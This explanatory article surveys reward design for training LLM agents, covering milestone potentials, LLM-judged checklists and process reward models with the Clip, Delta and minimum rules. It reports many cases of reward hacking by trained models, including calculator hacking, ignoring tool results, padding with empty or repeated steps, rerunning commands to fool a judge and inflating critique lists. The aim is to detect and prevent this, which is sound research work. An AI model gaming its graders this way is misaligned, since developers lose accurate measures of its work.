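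Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it similarly learned to avoid penalties by asking the user clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Banning questions would have been a poor fix because asking is sometimes the right thing to do. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had done nothing. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but they do not publish the new formula or say how often either fault occurred.

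They also argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because users notice when the agent fails to help. This works only if the users' reactions reach the training data. With the broken calls, Cursor's own filter removed the examples that would have revealed the problem.

A designer can look for such faults by also calculating the return of an agent that never takes the scored action, and comparing it with the returns of the honest attempt and the best loop. The calculation should include every way a rollout can drop out of the training data, such as an invalid call, a timeout or a crash.

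### Calls whose results the agent ignores

An agent can also make valid, varied calls and ignore the results. OpenAI found a related behaviour in its released model GPT-5.1, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call "calculator hacking" and identify as a new form of reward hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The forum user Jayjader quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, that attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

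Calculator hacking continued in a later model, GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues measured it at 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns in ChatGPT conversations. Their simulation had predicted 1.7, and they attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. A designer could check for this kind of bug before training by scoring some web calls that contain only arithmetic. If those calls earn the reward for web use, the reward is faulty.

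*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem tool-call hacking. It defines this as an agent earning a high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers when its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. A correct answer does not rule this out, because the agent may remember the answer from its earlier training and run a search without using the results.

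They limit the definition to tools that retrieve information, such as search engines. They argue that code and mathematics tools are less exposed because their output often becomes the answer and errors are visible. The empty programs in DeepEyesV2 and CodeDance show that this distinction isn't absolute, since an agent can also run code only to appear to use a tool.

Ma and colleagues describe two signs of tool-call hacking. One is a collapse into a narrow or repetitive pattern of calls. They retrained DeepResearcher, a research agent, with more tools and a reward for correct format and answers. Web searches then made up 94.6% of its calls, while calls to the browser, which reads the pages a search finds, made up 3.2%. The agent therefore relied almost entirely on titles and short extracts.

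To follow the collapse during training, they calculated the entropy of the agent's tool use:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log K

Here p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. The value is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. For three tools with shares of 94.6%, 3.2% and 2.2%, it is about 0.22.

This collapse alone is weak evidence of gaming. The agent was not rewarded per call, so it gained nothing directly from repeated searches, and a search engine could be the best tool for most questions. Ma and colleagues explain the pattern as an accident of early training, in which one tool leads to some reward, training reinforces its use, and the agent gradually stops using the others.

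The other sign is that changing the tool results doesn't change the reasoning. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher continued as if the tool had returned useful information. The agent they trained with their own method, Proof-of-Use, marked the result as unhelpful and switched to another tool. They give one example and say the contrast holds across questions and steps, but don't report how often it occurs. Designers can run the same test on any agent that retrieves information, and should count how often the reasoning changes.

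### Rewards for traceable evidence

In Proof-of-Use, Ma and colleagues give every retrieved page or paragraph an identifier. After each tool result, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, which items it used. The training reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the rollout's format is invalid.

The first part checks the citations. A step scores +1 if the declaration has valid syntax, the cited items exist, and a "helpful" verdict cites at least one item or an "unhelpful" verdict cites none. Otherwise the step scores −1. The reward is the mean over all steps after the first, so an agent earns no more for ten correct citations than for one, and an agent that never calls a tool gets 0. But the agent can still cite an item without using it.

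The second part addresses this by changing the evidence. In each rollout, the trainer picks a random step with valid citations and calculates the probability q that the agent will declare the result helpful. If the agent declared it helpful, the trainer replaces the cited text with unrelated text and calculates the new probability, q′. The reward is q − q′, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives 0. If the agent declared the result unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is q′ − q.

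This part measures only the agent's verdict on the evidence. An agent could learn to give verdicts that respond to the evidence and still ignore it when writing the answer. The inserted passage may also be false, so the reward favours an agent that responds to relevant-looking text, even if it is unreliable.

Early in training, the third part of the reward depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer, as judged by another language model. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct. Even then, a wrong answer doesn't cancel the other two parts, so a rollout with perfect citations and verdicts can in principle earn up to two-thirds of the maximum. Without the support score, training was unstable and often collapsed late. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result.

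Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and tested it on these and five others. The table shows correctness scores from a language-model judge.

| Question set | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher with more tools | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
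| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Additional tools lowered DeepResearcher's score on five of the seven sets, which supports the claim that it had not learned to use them. Proof-of-Use has the highest judged score on every set, but another agent beats it on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Bamboogle when scored by F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one. Proof-of-Use also trained on a judge's score for correctness, which may favour it in the table.

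These results do not isolate the effect of the evidence rewards. Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their model on worked examples from GPT-5. Fine-tuning alone gave much lower scores, 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded correct answers as well as evidence.

Adding an irrelevant tool tests more directly how the agents choose tools. On two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and PQArefEval, this lowered DeepResearcher's scores by 7.1 and 4.5 points. Proof-of-Use's scores fell by only 1.7 and 0.4 points, although none of its rewards concerned the choice of tool.

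## Rewards for milestones and checklist items

A designer can reward what an agent achieves instead of the tool calls it makes. An agent building a sales database might earn credit for a clean customer table, a loaded sales table and a correct summary of monthly totals. Calls that change nothing then earn no reward, but the agent can still collect partial credit in ways the designer did not intend.

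An agent can satisfy an item in form only, or undo it and complete it again to earn the reward again. It can also earn the reward for a late item without doing the earlier work, for instance by typing plausible totals into the summary while the sales table is empty. When an item requires a list, such as the faulty records in a file, the agent can submit hundreds of guesses so that some of them match.

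Hu and colleagues built defences against all of these into TEV-GYM, their training set of long computing tasks.

### Comparing the work with a hidden correct state

TEV-GYM contains 1,170 tasks in seven fields, including data engineering, computer security and quantum computing. For each task, a program first generates a complete and correct record of the subject, which Hu and colleagues call the latent world. In the retail task, this is the true list of customers, products and transactions. The program writes the record into clean files and confirms that it can recover the whole record from them. It then damages the files in ways it can reverse, such as by adding duplicates. The agent receives the damaged files and a description of the task, but never the correct record.

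Because the damage is reversible, the agent can in principle work out the right answer from its own files, and the graders have the exact answer. A program called the progress scorer compares the agent's files with the hidden record. For a table, it measures precision (the share of the agent's records that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct records that the agent has found). For numbers, it allows a stated margin of error. Even a well-formed summary therefore earns little or nothing if it is full of zeros.

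### Limiting credit by the weakest prerequisite

Each milestone v has a weight w_v, and the weights add up to 1. The progress scorer gives the milestone a partial score c_v(s) between 0 and 1, based on the current workspace s. The milestone's credit is the lowest partial score among the milestone itself and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. The total is the potential:

Φ(s) = Σ w_v × min(c_v(s), partial scores of all prerequisites of v)

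Suppose the sales database has three milestones. The customer table has a weight of 0.2, the sales table 0.3 and the monthly totals 0.5. The sales table depends on the customer table, and the totals depend on the sales table.

| Workspace | Customers | Sales | Totals | Φ without the limit | Φ with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct totals, no tables | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Customers complete, half the sales, correct totals | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
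| Both tables complete, no totals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything complete, then customer table deleted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

The limit withholds all reward until both tables exist, so an agent can't earn as much by guessing the totals as it would by building the tables.

The limit can also penalize honest agents. An agent that calculates the right totals by a shorter route that needs no sales table gets 0. When an early milestone is badly wrong, improving a later one earns no credit until the agent fixes the early one. The designer therefore has to know which milestones really depend on each other. In TEV-GYM, the dependencies come from the same program that lays out the stages of the task.

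The step reward is 0.25 times the change in Φ, so undoing a milestone results in a debit, just as breaking a test does, and the agent can't earn the same milestone twice. The prerequisite limit makes the debit larger. If the agent deletes the customer table from the finished database, it loses the full 0.25 it has earned from milestones, and restoring the table only returns that amount.

### Testing the graders before training

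Hu and colleagues admit a task to the training set only if it passes eight automatic checks. One check uses 14 gaming probes, which are outputs that a cheating agent might produce. They include an empty output, a minimal file in the right format, a copy of the input and an answer hard-coded for one version of the task. They also include attempts to reach files outside the workspace or look up private answers. Every probe must score 0 from both the progress scorer and the final verifier, the separate program that decides whether the agent has passed.

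Other checks test whether partial credit matches the work done. Φ must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rise to 1 along a reference solution, and fall when finished work is destroyed. The designers' software also takes a correct solution, breaks the part that earns each reward component, and confirms that the component loses value. Outputs that are plausible but outdated must fail.

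The progress scorer and the final verifier share no code with each other or with the two reference solvers. If the progress scorer had a rounding error and accepted wrong totals, the verifier could still reject them, and the agent would earn at most 0.25. The two solvers were written independently and must produce identical outputs, because a disagreement suggests that the task description is ambiguous. But coding agents helped write all these programs, so separate programs could still contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

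The probes cover only the exploits that the designers thought of, and they start from the untouched input files. An agent in training may find other exploits, or combine one with real work. Format alone may also earn a small reward, since some rollouts on the retail task ended with Φ at 0.05 for a readable database with part of the required table layout. This seems to conflict with the rule that a minimal file in the right format must score 0. A designer could test such cases by adding probes taken from the lowest-scoring rollouts of real agents.

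### What the agent is now trained to do

The total reward of a rollout that ends in workspace s_T is

R = 1[pass] + 0.25 Φ(s_T)

Here 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits a workspace that the verifier accepts, and 0 otherwise. A passing rollout gets a reward of 1.25, and a failing one gets at most 0.25. An agent that builds a perfect database but never submits it gets 0.25.

Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the final potential is zero. Hu and colleagues give up that guarantee so that failed rollouts can receive different rewards. They tested this on 12 versions of the retail task, running eight rollouts per version with an untrained model and eight with a trained one. None of the 192 rollouts passed, but the potential Φ varied within each of the 24 groups of eight.

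Their appendix explains that although a passing rollout still earns more than any failing one, an agent that passes more often can earn less on average. For example, an agent that never passes and always ends with Φ at 0.9 earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. An agent that passes 15% of the time and otherwise ends with Φ at 0.1 earns an average of 0.15 × 1.25 + 0.85 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.209, so training favours the agent that never passes.

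Hu and colleagues derive how large this distortion can be. If the agents pass with probabilities p₁ < p₂ and the weight on Φ is λ, the reward can favour the less successful agent only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

At λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 0.2. They consider this a small concession and argue that any harm would show in the pass rates they report. But an untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved only 3.2% of the TEV-GYM tasks in one attempt each, and at such low rates a gap of 20 percentage points covers most of the improvement a developer could hope for early in training. They used λ = 0.25 in every run and did not tune it. Whether so small a weight offers any protection when a whole group fails depends on how the trainer normalizes rewards.

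### How much the milestone reward helped

Hu and colleagues compared several versions of the training, using Qwen3.5-9B as the model. They tested each version on ALE-CM, a set of 18 computing and mathematics tasks, with five rollouts per task.

| Training | Mean score | Mean of the best of five | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 |
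| Outcome plus change in Φ | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 |
| The same, without a separate baseline for each turn | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome plus Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome only, with a verifier based on what the agent sees | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |
| Outcome only, with tasks written entirely by a language model | 0.23 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 |

The milestone reward raised the mean score by 0.04 over outcome reward alone. The number of tasks solved differed by only one, so these results support a gain in partial completion more than a gain in success. None of the runs removed the prerequisite limit, the probes or the separation of the graders, so the experiments don't show how much gaming each of these prevents.

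One row does show an effect of a loose reward. There, the agent received Φ itself at every turn instead of the change in Φ, so a turn that left a nearly finished workspace untouched scored as well as the turn that had brought it to that state. The trained agent produced longer rollouts, and more of them reached the length limit before it submitted. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the repeated reward for high-potential states. The mean score was still 0.29, so a developer who looked only at that number would have missed the problem.

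### Items that a language model judges

An ordinary software repository doesn't come with a set of correct intermediate states, so a designer may have to use a language model to judge whether the agent has completed a checklist item. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained agents this way on software engineering and command-line tasks.

The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Another language model translates the plan into conditions that must hold at the end of each stage. It writes these conditions in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A model then assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a language-model judge decides the others. Lean therefore guarantees that the verdict follows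 from these individual judgements, but the judgements themselves may be wrong.

A stage earns β = +1 if its conditions hold and −1 if they don't. The outcome α is +1 for success and −1 for failure. Each step in the stage receives

r = α + 0.5β if the rollout succeeds, and r = α + 0.2β if it fails

Wang, Friedland and colleagues expected the agent to exploit the judge. If a condition asks for repeated attempts to fix a fault and test again, they wrote, the agent could rerun the same test command several times and mislead the judge without fixing anything. They therefore added six rules that can only lower a step's reward:

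- The agent runs the same command for the third time in a row.
- A command does nothing, or only waits.
- A command prints fixed text and neither inspects nor changes anything.
- A script contains only such print statements.
- A step before the last one contains no tool call.
- The agent reruns a command in the same stage although it has changed nothing in between.

A step that breaks a rule receives −1, or its ordinary reward if that is lower. Following the rules earns no bonus, so the agent cannot collect reward from them.

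| | Stage judged complete | Stage judged incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollout, ordinary step | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Successful rollout, step that breaks a rule | −1 | −1 |
| Failed rollout, ordinary step | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Failed rollout, step that breaks a rule | −1 | −1.2 |

The trainer uses these values only in groups where no rollout succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups, every step receives the outcome α, so neither stage rewards nor penalties apply.

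The scores in the table leave a loophole in failed rollouts. Suppose an agent runs the same test three times and the judge accepts the stage as complete. The third run scores −1, and the other steps in the stage score −0.8. If the judge had marked the stage incomplete, the third run would have scored −1.2. The trainer compares steps from the same kind of stage across the group, so if most of the other rollouts score −1.2, even the penalized step has a positive advantage. A designer could close the loophole by subtracting the penalty from −1.2 for every such step, whatever the judge decides.

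Wang, Friedland and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on software tasks for 30 steps, with and without the rules, and measured its success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model solved 44.0% of the issues before training, 56.0% after training with the rules, and 49.4% after training without them. The model trained without the rules also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the model did before training, and made 18.7% more tool calls than the model trained with the rules.

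The agent learned to game the judge with commands that print fixed text, placeholder commands, and repeated commands that only read files. The paper mentions rerunning a test to imitate a cycle of fixes and retries only as an example of what the designers expected. It gives no count of repeated commands for training on outcome reward alone, so it is unclear how much of the increase the stage rewards caused.

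With the rules in place, these behaviours almost disappeared. But the same rules were used to both penalise and measure the behaviours, so they would miss an agent that had learned a different pointless routine. For example, it could add a blank line to a scratch file between two runs of the same test, so that the runs were no longer consecutive and something had changed in between.

### When the agent writes its own checklist

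In *Lean4AgenticRL*, the agent's own plan determines the items it has to complete, so the agent could also game the reward by planning easy stages. The trainer reduces this incentive by applying only the outcome reward to the text of the plan, which means that writing an easy plan earns nothing directly.

One case from the paper shows how weak items can still earn credit. The task was to write a list of text substitutions that turns a chess position into every position White can legally reach in one move. Wang, Friedland and colleagues took the 27-billion-parameter model at four points in its training and scored its attempts afterwards with the training judge.

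| Training steps | Stages judged complete | Final tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| 40 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| 80 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| 120 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

In the untrained model's attempt, one completed stage required only that the output file stay below certain size limits. The file did, but its substitutions turned every position into an empty line. At step 80, the judge accepted the final verification stage although the program failed two of the four tests. The program allowed castling out of check, which is illegal. The plan had required only that the squares between king and rook be empty and that the player still have the right to castle.

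These attempts show that an agent can complete its checklist and still produce a broken result, because it wrote the checklist from the same misunderstanding of the task. They do not show that the agent deliberately planned easy stages. The number of stages fell during training, but the number of passed tests rose.

The judge also makes ordinary mistakes. Wang, Friedland and colleagues used a stronger language model to review 5,912 stage rewards from training and found 4.84% of them wrong, most often because the judge could read only part of a long record. The reviewer also found errors in 8.03% of the conditions and 6.21% of the assignments of steps to stages. The researchers checked 180 of the reviewer's verdicts themselves and disagreed with one. But an average error rate is a poor measure of gaming, because training draws the agent toward cases where the judge errs in its favour. A designer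 would learn more from the error rate among stages that contain repeated or empty commands.

### Lists that the agent can fill with guesses

A checklist item can also require several findings. In one TEV-GYM task, the agent gets an inventory of 430 cloud computing resources and must identify which ones the company could shrink, move or delete to save money. The correct list has 148 entries, of which 145 are in the inventory and three appear only in a screenshot. An agent that recommends changing everything in the inventory reaches a recall of 145/148, or 98%, without any analysis.

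Its precision is only 145/430, or 34%. The task's rubric therefore scores the list by F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agent that lists everything gets 0.50, so guessing loses half the credit for this item.

The rest of the rubric shows the opposite risk. Coverage of the list counts for 30% of the grade, and another 30% depends on whether the agent recommends the right action for the entries that match the correct list. If the grader divides by the number of matched entries, an agent that submits a single matching entry with the right action gets all of the second 30%, plus 15% for a complete report format, even though its F1 is about 0.01. This rubric grades the finished report, and only a perfect report passes, but a designer who used such an item as a step reward should divide by the number of entries in the correct list instead.

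This kind of guessing has occurred in training, though by a judge model rather than an agent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained language models to compare two answers, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward measured how well the critiques agreed with those of human reviewers. At first the researchers measured this by recall, the share of the human reviewers' points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques. Its training reward rose, but it did worse on separate tests.

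Suppose the human reviewers make four points. A model that writes four critiques and matches three of the points has a recall of 0.75. A model that writes 40 critiques and matches all four has a recall of 1, but an F1 of only 0.18.

Testing the measure on a fixed set of critiques had not revealed this weakness. Wang, Wang and colleagues had labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checked which measure agreed best with the labels. Recall agreed on 46, the best result of all, when the strongest of their three scoring models compared every point. The critiques came from models that had not yet trained against recall, so few of them would have exploited it.

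The researchers switched to F1 and compared only the main points of each critique. In longer training runs, with this reward and with a learned scorer that imitated it, the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

The paper doesn't explain why repetition raised the score, but a simple counting error would be enough to cause it. Suppose the human reviewers make two points, and the model matches one of them and adds three wrong critiques. Its precision is 0.25, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.33. If it repeats the correct critique nine more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61. The model received full credit whenever F1 was above 0.5, so the repetition would turn a failing review into a passing one.

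Wang, Wang and colleagues then instructed the scoring model to check first whether the critiques repeat the same argument. They give no figures for either exploit or for the effect of this change. A designer can remove exact copies with a few lines of code before scoring, but recognizing a paraphrase requires a language model, which the agent can also learn to fool.

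## Learned step scores: repetition and limits on the total

A process reward model (PRM) can score any step, so the designer doesn't need a hidden correct state or a list of milestones. Many PRMs give each step a score between 0 and 1. If the trainer adds up these scores, even a poor extra step usually raises the total, because it scores a little above zero.

Two studies trained models using the sum of learned step scores as the reward. Training failed in both, and they proposed different limits on the total. Both tested models of at most 7 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning without tools, so their results apply only partly to agents.

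### A model that wrote "nothing" for reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the return from each point in a solution. Each step earned its PRM score, and a correct answer earned another 5. A further term, omitted from the calculations below, kept the model close to its starting point.

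The training data for the process reward model came from sampled solutions cut off after each step. A 7-billion-parameter model completed each partial solution eight times, and a step counted as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can therefore count as correct when it follows a good beginning, because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

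During training, the solutions grew longer and the steps grew shorter, until some consisted of a single word or an emoji. One sample, responding to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no mathematics. Later, an emoji scored 0.20, the word "ready" 0.12 and the word "nothing" 0.13. The sample's return was 146.42. No step can score above 1, so the sample must have had more than 140 steps. At 0.13 per step, 39 one-word steps add more reward than a correct answer.

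### Inserting repetition into correct solutions

Gao and colleagues then devised a test that needs no training run. They added repetition to a correct solution and calculated how much the return changed. If the return rises, the reward favours the padded solution. They tried three kinds of padding: meaningless steps such as "Step done" at the end, copies of a step from the middle, and copies of the final sentence with the answer.

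With raw PRM scores, the first two kinds of padding greatly raised the return. Two common remedies for excessive length also failed, including a length penalty, which subtracts an amount c for each step. The penalty helps only if c is larger than the score of a padding step. With c = 0.1, a step that scores 0.15 still adds 0.05 to the return. With c = 1, no step adds to the return, but the model then gains by writing as few steps as possible. Under the length penalty, all three kinds of padding raised the return when there was enough of it.

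Length normalization divides each step's score by the number of steps, so the total equals the average score. Padding a solution with safe steps can still raise that average. In the test, repeating the final sentence enough times gave the padded solution a higher return than the original.

An agent designer can run the same test on recorded rollouts by inserting harmless tool calls and their results into successful ones. Like the gaming probes in TEV-GYM, the test covers only the cases the designer thinks of.

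### The Clip and Delta rules

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that limit the total. Let r_k be the PRM score of step k in a solution with K steps. The Clip rule replaces it with

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above η gets 0, and a step below it gets a negative reward. No step can therefore add to the total, however many steps the model writes.

The Delta rule pays differences between neighbouring scores:

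- r_k − r_{k+1} for each step before the second-to-last
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which the outcome reward already covers

From step k onwards, these rewards form a telescoping sum:

(r_k − r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} − r_{k+2}) + … + r_{K−1} = r_k

The step rewards of the whole solution therefore add up to r_1, the score of its first step.

For example, we insert 100 steps before the last step of a correct four-step solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. The table shows the return, including 5 for the correct answer, with η set to 0.5 and the length penalty set to 0.1.

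| Rule | No padding | 100 empty steps scoring 0.15 | 100 copies of a line scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 8.60 | 23.60 | 103.60 |
| Sum with length penalty | 8.20 | 13.20 | 93.20 |
| Average score | 5.90 | 5.18 | 5.95 |
| Clip | 5.00 | −30.00 | 5.00 |
| Delta | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With the plain sum, even a wrong answer with 100 empty steps earns 18.60, more than twice as much as the correct answer without them. Under Clip, each empty step lowers the total by 0.35. Under Delta, the third step earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, the first 99 empty steps earn nothing and the last earns 0.15, so the total stays the same.

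The Clip rule still gives no reward for a useful step, and it makes the total depend on η. If η is too high, ordinary steps also lose reward, and the model can avoid the losses by writing fewer of them. The empty steps in the example lose no reward if η is below 0.15.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's, so each step's return is the outcome reward plus that step's own score, without the scores of later steps. The theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover this, because a step that the PRM scores highly now has a higher return than one it scores low, whether or not the step helps. Delta also requires a trainer that calculates a separate return for each step. If the trainer uses only the rollout's total, as the basic form of GRPO does, only the first step's PRM score counts.

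The formula also has a weakness at the end of a solution. Suppose the model is ready to write the correct answer. Writing it now has a return of 5, while writing an empty step first gives that step a return of 5.15. The same is true after every empty step, so Delta alone still gives the model a small reason to delay. Applying Clip first removes this reason, because it lowers the empty step's return to 5 − 0.35 = 4.65. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, and their training with Delta alone was stable.

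### How much the limits helped

Gao and colleagues tested the trained models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Greedy accuracy in the table is the model's accuracy when it always chose its most probable next token.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome plus raw PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
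| Outcome plus normalized PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome plus normalized PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Outcome plus Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on raw scores lowered the model's accuracy well below its starting level within one epoch (one pass through the training problems). Normalizing the scores only delayed the decline, so a developer who stopped after two epochs would have missed it. Clip and Delta each kept training stable for all five epochs.

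However, the best combination raised greedy accuracy by only 0.86 points over outcome reward alone. A score near 31% on the 5,000 MATH test problems has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the combination changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.42 to +0.86 points. With random sampling, it improved every model's accuracy, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The limits therefore repaired the damage from the PRM, but training without the PRM would have given nearly the same accuracy.

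### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced the problem to the sum itself. When people use a PRM to choose the best of several finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues applied the same principle to training and called their method PURE. If step w has the lowest score in an n-step solution, the return from step t is

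G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

A step's value is the average of this return over the ways the solution may continue. Steps up to the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and later steps get nothing.

The next table applies both rules to a wrong nine-step solution from their training. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The model plans in the first three steps and tries to solve the problem in the other six.

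| Step | PRM score | Return with summation | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

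Before the trainer subtracts a baseline, summing the step scores rewards planning and penalizes every attempt to solve the problem. Negative scores for wrong steps don't prevent this, because only the solving steps risk being wrong. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum penalizes the planning steps too when the attempt fails.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation that requires changing only the rewards, not the rest of the training code. They multiply each score r_i by the weight

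exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

and add up the results. The lower the score, the larger its weight, and as T approaches zero the sum approaches the minimum. They set T to 0.1.

Padding can still raise the total somewhat under this approximation. In the four-step example above, the total is 0.89 instead of the true minimum of 0.85, and adding 100 copies of a line scoring 0.95 raises it to 0.95. If the weakest step scores 0.20 instead of 0.85, the copies raise the total only from 0.20 to 0.24. Padding can therefore hide a slightly weak step but not a bad one, and the total never exceeds the highest single score.

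### Results with and without correct answers

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems. In the mixed setting, they added an outcome reward for a correct answer on 800 of these problems and used the PRM alone for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
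| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, minimum, with 10% outcome rewards | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With summation, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the 800 answers. By step 80, its average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, well below the untrained model's. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, with or without the answers. Runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with outcome reward alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five tests.

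The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a test with 40 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5% on it in the mixed setting and 60.0% with outcome reward alone, a difference of nine problems. On the other four tests, its average gain was 0.6 points. The two other models gained more than 3 points on those four tests, so the mixture helped them beyond AMC23. But all these scores come from the best saved version of each model, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

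*Logs of PURE*, the training records that Cheng and colleagues published, also qualifies their case against summation. When they used the correct answers to all 8,000 problems, summation was stable as well and reached 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum. The choice between the two methods therefore made little difference when the outcome reward covered every problem, although it mattered greatly when the reward covered only a tenth of them.

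That result seems to conflict with the failure that Gao and colleagues saw, since they also had an outcome reward for every problem. The reason may be that their PRM gave positive scores to empty steps, whereas the one in PURE can give negative scores. The algorithms and base models also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Three ways to exploit the scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits from their experiments. In the first, the model plans without solving. Asked to calculate a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply, but never inserted a number. Summing the step scores encouraged this by giving high returns to the planning steps.

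In another exploit, the model stopped writing blank lines, which the trainer used to separate steps, so its whole solution counted as one step. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score can favour this. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a five-step solution avoids low scores 59% of the time, compared with 90% for a one-step solution.

However, Cheng and colleagues attribute the behaviour to their baseline, the average step score of the other solutions, which they subtracted once for every step. Suppose two solutions each earn a total of 0.8, one in a single step and the other in eight, and the average to subtract is 0.2. The short solution ends with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the long one ends with 0.8 − (8 × 0.2) = −0.8. They replaced this baseline with one that does not depend on the number of steps.

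In the last exploit, the model answered with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all instead of a solution. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a high score to a harmless opening even if the solution ends there. This happened in every experiment in which Cheng and colleagues trained with the PRM alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the minimum, it began at training step 270, when the PRM reward rose sharply and the share of correct answers fell.

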